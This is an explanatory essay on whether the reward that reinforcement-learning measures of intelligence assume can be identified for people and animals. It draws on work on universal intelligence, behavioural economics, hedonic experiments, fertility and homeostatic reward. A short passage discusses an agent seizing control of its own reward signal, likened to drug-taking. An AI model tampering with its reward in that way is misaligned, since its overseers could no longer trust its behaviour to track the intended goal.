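# Can human and animal reward be identified for reinforcement-learning measures of intelligence?

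## What do reward-based measures of intelligence need to know about a person or an animal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, representing how good its situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Some researchers measure an agent's intelligence by putting it into many different situations and adding up the reward it collects. The best known such measure is universal intelligence, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in the 2000s and meant to cover humans, dogs, flies and robots on one scale. The reward is easy to identify for a chess program but much harder to identify for a person or a dog, because nobody has written down what either of them is trying to collect.

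Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed ten definitions by psychologists into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this way of defining intelligence among those closest to consensus, for both human and non-human agents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still use the formal version to explain what they mean by superintelligence, though they do not use the score literally.

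An agent can only pursue a goal if it can find out what the goal is. Legg and Hutter gave every agent a reward channel, adapting the way animal trainers give food for the right behaviour. They chose this over building the goal into the agent, which would limit each agent to one goal, and over explaining the goal in words, which works for people but mostly fails for cats and dogs. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is then always to get more reward, but in a broader sense it is whatever the person who set up the rewards chose to reward. The method has a known problem in animal research, which is that an animal that can't solve the task looks the same as one that never worked out what the task was.

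### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter introduce their vocabulary with a gambling game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The game then repeats with new coins.

The player is the *agent*. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the *environment*, which in general means everything the agent interacts with. Each guess is an *action*, the way the coins land is the *observation*, and the dollar (or the lack of one) is the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a probabilistic one, by which the agent picks its next action given everything that has happened so far. "Always guess one" is the best policy with fair coins. It wins half the rounds, while "always guess none" wins a quarter. A better policy when the coins might be biased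 is to keep count of how they land and switch guesses if they look biased. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who keeps guessing "one" earns half of what she would by guessing "two".

The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. This definition doesn't specify the period over which to count reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and stays with it, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead, 936 to 900.

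The usual way to settle such cases is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. But any fixed factor sets a horizon, here roughly 20 steps, and some tasks need a longer one. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, with no parameter for each user to set. They therefore dropped discounting and instead required that the total reward from an environment, over all time, never exceed 1.

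The coin game as first described breaks this rule because a dollar for every win adds up without limit. Shrinking the prizes would fix this. If round one pays half a dollar, round two a quarter, and so on, the prizes add up to at most one dollar, and "always guess one" has a value of 0.5. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes the extreme case that the rule excludes, an environment that gives the same reward forever no matter what the agent does.

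Under the bound on total reward, each environment's schedule of rewards determines how much it matters to get reward quickly. This is convenient for a tester, but it hides the need to find out how much a living creature, such as a person or a rat, cares about later rewards, as well as what it cares about. Legg and Hutter guess in passing that people of age k usually plan no more than perhaps k years ahead.

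### From one game to all of them

Skill at one game is narrow, so the measure covers every environment that a computer program could describe and that keeps reward within the bound. There are infinitely many of these, so an ordinary average won't work. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, to measure how simple an environment is. The K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K because no short program can. The K of an environment μ (mu) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Every extra bit halves the weight, so a K of ten bits gives a weight of 1/1,024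 and a K of twenty gives about one in a million.

The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all the environments μ.

The formula calculates Υ (upsilon) by multiplying the value V that the policy achieves in each environment by that environment's weight, then adding the results. A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that acts at random also scores low. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score, but nobody can build it exactly because no program can compute K in general. For the same reason, nobody can use this formula to calculate the exact Υ of any other agent. The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer.

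The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that favor simple explanations do better on average.

Reward has no symbol of its own in the formula because it is part of the environment, μ. If two environments toss the coins in exactly the same way, but one rewards right guesses and the other rewards wrong ones, they are separate terms in the sum. Nearly two decades later, Genewein and colleagues also define an environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent sees of it) and a function that assigns the rewards.

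### A question on a blog

In June 2007, half a year before the long paper, a machine-learning blogger who signed himself Pierre posted the formula along with some doubts. When a commenter complained that reward remained undefined, Pierre defended the idea's generality but agreed that someone would have to define the reward for each agent, and that a human's reward was not easy to define. He asked whether he himself was trying to maximise money, pleasure, the number of his children or good food. He expected the model to do better at explaining the behaviour of simple animals, or at programming domestic robots, whose goal could be to help their owner as much as possible. He also wondered what would happen with an agent that got no reward. He later joked that a strange enough reward could make anything intelligent, even a stone, if its reward were its age.

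In the comments, Legg agreed that the reference computer was to some extent a free parameter, and that anyone who wanted a measure for human-sized things on earth could adjust the weights. But he said reward is "not a free parameter", because it comes from the environment and the set of environments already contains every computable one. Every agent does well in some environments and badly in others, where the reward is always zero. The environments that separate smart agents from dumb ones are those in which high reward depends on what the agent does, possibly in some very subtle way.

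Legg's answer describes the formula correctly. Nobody can raise a favourite agent's score by choosing a reward that suits it, because every agent faces the same rewards. But Pierre had asked what he was after in his own life, and Legg only explained how he would do if he took the test.

### Sitting a test and living a life

A reward is *assigned* if the tester or the environment defines it, like the points in a game or the food a rat gets for pressing the correct lever. A person or animal's *own* reward is what they themselves are trying to maximise, if there is such a thing. Legg was talking about assigned reward, and Pierre was talking about his own reward.

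Reward-based tests of intelligence use rewards that the tester assigns. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test in which the assignment is about as arbitrary as it could be. They generated random programs in a programming language with only a few symbols and used each program as an environment. In each round, the first symbol a program outputs is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. They discarded any program that computed for too long in a round. An agent's score is its average result over a large sample of these programs, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the agent wants.

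A person could take a test like this, and Legg and Hutter list "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard" among the things that could stand in for π. They expect a human to be able to spot and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say how a human would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they suggest that people may have less universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms, though this is difficult to know without experiments. They take it for granted that the person would try to maximise the reward on offer.

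A tester can do without the subject's own reward but needs the subject to care about the assigned one. Legg and Veness run every sampled program twice, the second time with the sign of all its rewards flipped. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both runs, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other on average, and it scores zero, the same as an agent that acts at random. A woman who ignored the numbers on the screen and pressed the keys to make a pattern she liked would therefore score zero, however skilfully she made it. Whether the subject cares about the assigned reward is a real question in tests of people as well as animals.

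Scoring somebody's ordinary life is different because there is only one environment, the world, and no score appears on a screen. Without a reward, V has no definite value, and different rewards give very different values for the same behaviour. In the coin game, a player might guess "none" in every round because she wants the host to keep his money. If the reward is the dollar, she wins a quarter of the rounds when she could have won half, and seems unintelligent. If the reward is the host keeping his money, she succeeds in three-quarters of the rounds, the best any policy can do with fair coins. Whether she plays better than a gambler who wants the dollar depends entirely on which reward is used to score them.

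Legg's method of scoring an agent on every possible reward can't measure a person's intelligence from the record of their life. The method is informative in a test because the agent sees the reward and can change course, but a life already lived is a fixed record. For any reward on which that record scores well, there is a reversed reward on which it scores equally badly. The reversed reward takes only a few more bits to describe, and averaging the two scores gives no information about how clever the person was.

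Pierre's reading also has support in one of the ten definitions that Legg and Hutter began with. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", and adds that some people want good grades while others want to become a good basketball player or actress. This defines intelligence in terms of own reward. Legg and Hutter replaced the goal with a reward signal, which made their definition much more general but left out what "you want". To measure Sternberg's kind of intelligence, or to find out whether a wild crow runs its life better than a wild rat does, we need to know what the person or animal wants. Convenient substitutes such as survival or number of offspring won't do, because by those measures, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

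### Where the reward sits

Legg and Hutter come closest to Pierre's question near the end of their paper, where they reply to critics of the bound on total reward. The critics object that a game like chess can easily satisfy such a bound, but that it seems odd to require it of the universe. Legg and Hutter concede more than the critics asked for, writing that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. In humans, they say, the interpretation is internal, as when someone touches a hot object and feels pain.

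Legg and Hutter see a problem with placing the reward inside the agent, because an agent in complete control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They suggest that the human counterpart might be taking drugs. They sketch a more accurate framework with an agent, an environment and a separate *goal system*, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The bound on total reward would then apply to the goal system and not to the rest of the environment. They nevertheless kept the goal system as part of the environment, because that was sufficient for their purposes and the bound was easy to add there. This also simplifies testing, since a tester who has fully specified the environment has specified the whole test.

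The shortcut is more of a problem for a researcher studying own reward. In the folded-in version, reward arrives from outside, like the coins. A person's goal system is part of her, so the researcher has to decide which part of her is the agent and which part gives the reward. The drug example shows how much depends on that decision. If the reward is whatever signal the goal system puts out, a man who raises the signal with a drug is doing very well for as long as he survives. If the reward is what the signal normally tracks, such as food or safety, he is doing badly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not take drugs, since an early death would leave little reward in the long run. His argument assumes the first view, on which it would be hard to object to a drug that was safe enough.

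In the same paper, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. He proposes that its reward be some combination of the robot's own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, and reward and punishment from teachers. A robot's designer can decide what its reward is, but a crow has no designer to ask.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, separates goals from environments in the mathematics itself. In what he calls pragmatic general intelligence, a goal g is a function that turns the history so far into a reward, and the agent receives the goal as an additional input. The score runs over environments and goals together. Leaving out a factor for the stretch of time over which it makes sense to judge each goal, it is

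Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(μ, g, π).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g within that environment. (This γ is not the discount factor, which is often written with the same letter.) Giving the goal its own symbol makes it easier to see what is missing in the human case. To score a woman on her own goals, γ would have to put its weight on the goals she actually has, and identifying those requires evidence about her that the formula can't provide.

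A reward signal may also not be the right thing to look for. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that standard AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They extend it to agents with a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations and needs no step-by-step signal. Total reward is one such function among many. A utility function makes it easier to describe someone who wants above all to have kept a promise, because what she cares about depends on the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter focus on decision theory and the design of safe AI. They mention people only in a footnote, where they say that the wider class of utility functions is perhaps also preferable for modelling human cognition.

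## Are people maximising money, pleasure, offspring or food?

If a person has a reward of their own, their choices should reflect it. Each of the four candidates predicts certain choices, and researchers have tested many of these predictions, usually while studying something other than intelligence.

### Money

Someone who maximised only money would work every hour they could stay awake. Nobody lives like this, so economists usually assume that people weigh income against the effort of earning it. If so, people should still never turn down free money, and they should work longer on days when hourly pay is higher.

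The ultimatum game tests the first prediction. One player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder maximising money should accept a single dollar. The economist Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiments in 1982. In the many repetitions since, responders have rejected about half of offers below a fifth of the total.

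Someone who thinks people maximise money can reply that, in ordinary life, a reputation for accepting bad deals attracts more of them. Refusing therefore earns more money in the long run, and people may carry the habit into a laboratory where it earns them nothing. They can also argue that people reject unfair offers because the sums are small. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported games from north-east India in which the largest sum was a thousand times the smallest, and the rejection rate for equally unfair offers fell towards zero as the sum grew. But a pure money-maximiser would not give up even a few dollars to punish a stranger's greed, and people do, although they will not give up a fortune.

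New York taxi drivers are useful for testing the second prediction because they can choose when to stop work. A driver typically leases a cab for twelve hours at a fixed fee and keeps all the fares and tips. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) estimated the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%, which economists call the wage elasticity. It should be positive if drivers work more when work pays more. It was significantly negative in two of the three samples, and for inexperienced drivers it averaged about −1.

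A daily income target would produce an elasticity of −1. A driver who aims for $200 works ten hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and eight hours on a day that pays $25, so she earns $400 in 18 hours. If she worked eight hours on the slow day and ten on the busy one, she would earn $410 in the same time, so the target costs her $10. Camerer and colleagues explained such targets by loss aversion: drivers dislike falling a dollar short of a normal day's income more than they like earning a dollar above it.

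The economist Henry Farber has been disputing this since 2005. His first paper on it, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, examined whether drivers stopped work after each trip. Those who had already earned more were somewhat more likely to stop, but the link was too weak for him to reject the standard model. Farber (2008), *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, allowed for targets and found that a driver's target would have to vary a lot from day to day, and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

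Farber's third reply, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), used electronic records of over five million shifts. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so if a trip sheet shows ten hours for a nine-hour shift, the shift looks too long and the pay too low. Enough of these errors will make low pay seem to go with long hours, a problem Camerer and colleagues had also recognised. Both studies dealt with it by using other drivers' earnings on the same day in place of the driver's own. With far more drivers to draw on, Farber got an elasticity of about 0.59, meaning that drivers worked roughly 6% more hours on days that paid 10% more. Without the correction, the same records gave −0.10. He also found that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit the trade, while those who stayed learned to work more when pay was higher.

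The dispute continued because a driver's income target may change during the day. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used 5.8 million shifts from 2013 to study how the timing of income affects when drivers stop. For a driver who has worked eight and a half hours, having earned 10% more so far raises the chance of stopping by 3%. If all the extra money came in the last hour, the chance rises by 10%, while extra money from the first four hours makes little or no difference. They argue that drivers overreact to a surprise and then get used to it. The point from which a driver judges gains and losses adjusts to about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four. This fits both sets of findings better than a fixed target or no target.

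Studies of other workers also disagree about whether people work towards an income target. In Singapore, *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treated passenger no-shows as random bad luck and found that drivers' responses were consistent with income targets. In Sweden, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply under Temporary Wage Increases*, randomly gave some sellers of a street paper a 25% bonus per copy. These sellers worked longer hours and took fewer days off, the opposite of what an income target predicts. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya and found that many treated the cash they needed that day as their target. They suggest that drivers may use this target to make themselves keep going in such an exhausting job.

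Neither side of the taxi dispute thinks drivers maximise money. Farber's driver weighs money against time off, and in Thakral and Tô's model the value of a dollar also depends on what the driver has come to expect. The Kenyan drivers want money as a means to something else, as nearly everyone probably does. A measure of intelligence that used income as the reward would penalise all these drivers for stopping work when they could still earn more.

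### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that pain and pleasure govern us in all we do. He thought the value of a pleasure depends partly on how intense it is and how long it lasts. If he was right about human motives, people should choose whatever they expect to give them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and they should count an hour of mild pain as worse than half an hour of the same pain.

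The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later distinguished two meanings that Bentham's word "utility" had acquired. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels from moment to moment, added up over its length. *Decision utility* is the weight that an outcome carries in somebody's choices. An economist can infer decision utility from what people choose, but measuring experienced utility requires asking them how they feel at the time or finding some other sign of it. The claim that people maximise pleasure means that the two kinds of utility agree.

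*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this with cold water. In one trial, 32 male students each held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which is still unpleasant but less so. Half the students did the shorter trial first, and the trials were seven minutes apart. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

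The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so someone trying to minimise pain would never choose it, but 22 of the 32 students did. During each trial they had turned a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the last half-minute of the long one it fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

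Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst and last moments, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. In earlier work, Kahneman and Carol Varey had shown people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly from someone else, taken every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The first series has a higher total, 19 against 15, but its worst and last ratings average 6, compared with 8 for the second. The students in the cold-water experiment mostly knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information, and one said afterwards that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

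A Benthamite can say that the students wanted less pain and that their memories misled them. Kahneman and colleagues broadly agree. They call the choice a mistake, and they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water. The experiment was also small and the pain was mild. But if the Benthamite is right, a researcher can't infer a person's reward from their choices, even in a case this simple, because anyone who assumed that the students chose well would wrongly conclude that they liked cold water.

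Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, made a different argument against the pleasure view in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank, believing it was all real. If pleasure is all you want, you should plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to actually do things, and most people in later surveys did refuse.

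They may have had other reasons to refuse, such as a fear that the machine would break down, or attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked students to suppose that they were already in the machine, and whether they wanted to leave for their real life. When he told them nothing about that life, they split about evenly. So part of the original refusal does seem to come from preferring whatever life one has. But about half of them said they would swap a life they knew for a real one of unknown quality, which a person who cared only about pleasure has no obvious reason to do. These answers are about a machine that doesn't exist, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which people actually put a hand in cold water.

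In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people about more ordinary decisions. One scenario offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six. People said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched about four times out of five. When they differed, people often chose the option they thought would give them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, higher social status or a happier family.

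Expected happiness predicts most of the choices, so pleasure does well on this test. But the choices were hypothetical, and a disagreement in one case out of five is large if the aim is to find the single thing that people maximise. A defender of pleasure could reply that purpose and a happy family are also pleasures, which a survey question about happiness doesn't measure. That may be partly true, but if "pleasure" covers whatever people choose, the theory no longer predicts anything.

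### Offspring

People alive today descend from those who left descendants, so we would expect natural selection to have made us want as many surviving children as possible. If so, people with more money would use it to raise more children, and nobody would use contraception except to space births so that more of the children survive.

Contraception is very common, and people mostly use it to have fewer children. Average fertility has fallen as countries have become richer, and in South Korea it was about 0.7 children per woman in 2023. In many earlier societies, high-ranking men had more children than others, but the population researcher Daniel Vining found that in modern societies the people with the most wealth and status tended to have fewer. He argued in 1986 that this was the central theoretical problem for human sociobiology, the study of human behaviour as a product of natural selection.

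Later work complicates the pattern for men. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported in 2008 that among British men born in 1958, those with higher incomes had slightly more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. But the difference was far smaller than the richer men could have afforded. Clinics also have to advertise for sperm donors, which they would not need to do if many men wanted as many offspring as possible.

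One defence of the idea that people maximise offspring is that two well-educated children might leave more grandchildren than six poor ones. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 by following the descendants of about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. Small families produced richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them, even generations later.

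The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides give a better answer, although it abandons offspring as the reward. They say that living things execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation here is a trait, such as a taste for sugar or sexual desire, that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce in the conditions of their time. Without contraception, people with sexual desire will usually have children whether or not they want any, but contraception lets them act on the same desire without having children. So selection can explain people's motives, but it doesn't follow that any of those motives is a wish for as many descendants as possible. Many people do badly want children, but most of them want only two or three.

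A researcher could ignore what people want and score them by number of offspring, as biologists do when they measure fitness. Legg and Hutter raise this idea while discussing how to validate a test of animal intelligence. A children's IQ test gets some support from predicting school performance, but it is unclear what a test for animals should predict. Counting offspring would rank bacteria highest. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could have about a billion descendants in ten hours if the food lasted, and no primate could match that through intelligence.

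### Food

Food seems the most promising candidate for a simple animal, and it is the reward experimenters usually give. But more food isn't always better, even for a rat. A rat that has eaten enough stops working for pellets, so the value of the next pellet depends on the state of the rat's body.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a definition of reward. Homeostasis is the regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar so that they stay within narrow limits. Each of these variables has a set point, which is its ideal level. Keramati and Gutkin define the animal's *drive*, D, as a measure of how far its body is from all the set points together:

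D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, and so on for the others. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance from the set points. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points and punishing if it moves the body further away.

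Suppose only blood sugar matters, its set point is 10 units, and a hungry rat is at 4. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Each pellet raises blood sugar by 2 units.

| Pellet | Distance from set point, before and after | Drive, before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, then 4 | 36, then 16 | 20 |
| Second | 4, then 2 | 16, then 4 | 12 |
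| Third | 2, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0, then 2 (too high) | 0, then 4 | −4 |

The pellets are identical, but the first gives five times as much reward as the third, and the fourth is a punishment. A pellet's reward depends on the rat's other needs too. If the rat is also 6 units short of water, the first pellet reduces its drive from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is only 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin say this fits experiments in which one need suppresses another, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour.

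The definition also gives a reason for animals to discount later rewards. The rewards from the three useful pellets add up to 36, which is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A rat that first let itself get hungrier, to a distance of 8, would lose 28 and then gain 64 by eating its way to the set point, for the same total of 36. Without discounting, the two rats do equally well, although one put itself in danger. Discounting gives the rat that eats at once a higher total. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of its drive.

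Psychologists have often said both that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek, which is circular. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by defining reward in terms of the body, which a researcher can examine without first watching what the animal chooses.

But bodily need alone doesn't predict what animals work for. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but would not peck for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach, although both quench thirst. They conclude that the brain calculates reward by estimating what food or water will do for the body, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine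 Responding* later applies the theory to salt, where the animal's response depends on both its need and the taste.

Overeating is harder to fit into this definition. For very fatty, sugary or salty food, Keramati and Gutkin add an extra reward, T, that doesn't depend on need, and their simulated animal then eats until it settles above its set point. This is plausible, but it loses some of the definition's appeal, because T can't be measured from blood sugar and the researcher has to go back to watching what the animal eats. The researcher can also freely choose the set points and the numbers n and m. Most of the paper's support comes from simulations that reproduce known results.

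People are an even harder case. The theory can explain why a hungry person wants money, because money predicts food and so acquires value through learning. It is much less able to explain why someone who is warm and fed spends the evening practising the violin. Hunger strikers deliberately move further from their set points every day for a cause. A defender of the theory could add the cause to the list of things with a set point, but would then have to derive the list from the person's behaviour rather than their physiology.

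### Ranking two people

Imagine twins, Ada and Ben, who started adult life with the same health, schooling and savings. Ada is now rich, childless and discontented. Ben is poor and contented, and has five children. A scorer who knows everything about both lives has to judge which twin has been better at achieving goals.

| Reward | Ada | Ben | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $4,010,000 | $10,000 | Ada |
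| Pleasure (average mood out of 10) | 4 | 8 | Ben |
| Offspring | 0 | 5 | Ben |
| Food | Near her set points | Near his set points | Neither |

Ada scores higher than Ben on money but lower on pleasure and offspring. They score about the same on food as long as Ben can afford regular meals, because once Ada has eaten enough, more money doesn't improve her score. If Ben sometimes skips dinner so that the children can eat, Ada scores higher on food too.

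The pleasure row depends on which kind of pleasure the scorer counts. Ben may be content when he thinks about his life as a whole but tired and interrupted for most of the day, while Ada has comfortable days but thinks poorly of her life as a whole. If so, Ben still scores higher on remembered pleasure, but Ada may score higher on Kahneman's experienced utility.

None of these rows uses what the twins wanted. If Ada set out to get rich and Ben set out to have a big family, both have done well, and it isn't obvious how to compare four million dollars with five children. If Ada wanted a family and kept putting it off for work, she has done badly by her own standards, even though her life and bank balance are the same. A scorer could combine money and children into one score, but the ranking would depend on the exchange rate. Ada would rank above Ben only if each child counted for less than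 $800,000.

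## Does a person have a single reward to be found?

Comparing Ada with Ben would be much easier if a single quantity explained everything each of them did, with money, moods and children all counting towards it. That quantity could be a reward that correctly describes a person's preferences, whatever happens in their brain, or one that their brain actually produces and works to increase. Mathematicians and psychologists have tested the first idea, and neuroscientists have tested the second.

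### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received at each step. On this view, a woman who wants to finish a novel and wants her daughter to be happy would have a single reward that combines the two and determines how much progress on the novel would make up for a given loss of her daughter's happiness.

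Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and suggest that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that maximises the food it eats. It has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, so a single simple reward can require many abilities. But a squirrel that maximised its number of offspring would need to find nuts too. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about where intelligence comes from, we can't tell from a real squirrel's abilities which reward it has.

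*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that it is a mistake to assume reward can be a single number. If that is right, there may be no overall ranking of Ada and Ben.

### Five conditions

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out exactly what must be true of someone's goals for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries with histories as prizes. They prove that one summed reward can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to found modern utility theory.

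Completeness requires a person to judge, for any two options, either that one is better or that they are equally good. Suppose Maria can take a job abroad or stay near her elderly father, and can't say that either is better. If she were truly indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year would make her prefer the job. If she still can't say which is better, then she isn't indifferent, and no pair of numbers can represent her attitude, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a reward function can't encode a goal whose parts are impossible to compare or to put on a common scale.

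Transitivity rules out going round in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice has to prefer tea to juice.

Independence means that someone who prefers one thing to another keeps that preference when each becomes one possible prize in otherwise identical lotteries. A family might want as much fun as possible at the weekend but refuse to spend more than $100 on average. A zoo trip costs $100 and provides 5 units of fun, a theme park costs $150 and provides 9, and staying at home costs nothing and provides none. The family prefers the zoo to the park because the park is over budget. But the preference changes if they toss a coin and stay at home on tails. If heads means the zoo, the average cost is $50 and the average fun is 2.5. If heads means the park, the average cost is $75 and the average fun is 4.5. Both are within budget, so the family now prefers the park. Wanting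 to stay within a budget is ordinary, but Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to show that goals with a limit attached can break independence.

Continuity excludes anything of infinite importance. If a man prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to being killed, there must be some chance of death small enough that he would accept it for the extra $10. People accept such chances when they drive across town for a discount. A monk who would refuse any risk of breaking his vows, whatever he stood to gain, would violate continuity.

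These four conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort. They allow us to assign a utility to every history, and the reward for an event can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But the same event may get a different reward after every different past, so calculating it could require a perfect memory of the person's whole life. Bowling and colleagues want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this they need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures must shrink the difference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step, or leave the difference unchanged. In symbols, the utility of a step t followed by a future h is

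u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Say a concert is worth 10 and a film 6, and both require standing in a queue, which has a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9. Queueing for the concert and then seeing it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and doing the same for the film is worth 4.4. The queue shrinks the gap from 4 to 3.6, and it would have to shrink any other gap by a tenth as well. Unlike an ordinary discount factor, γ can differ from one step to the next, so the theorem allows for people who discount some delays more than others.

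If a person's preferences meet all five conditions, the reward is unique apart from the choice of unit, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to identify it. However, the theorem shows only that the person has the preferences they would have if they were maximising this reward. It doesn't show that the reward exists anywhere in the person.

### A different dish for dinner

Suppose a man eats either pasta or curry at lunch and at dinner, and wants only that the two meals differ. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express a task with this structure. Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state.

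To see why, let pasta and curry have rewards a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner. The two acceptable days are worth a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable days are worth a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so whatever numbers we choose, at least one unacceptable day must be worth at least as much as one of the acceptable days. The man also violates the fifth condition, because eating curry for lunch reverses his preference between the two dinners, and multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't change its sign.

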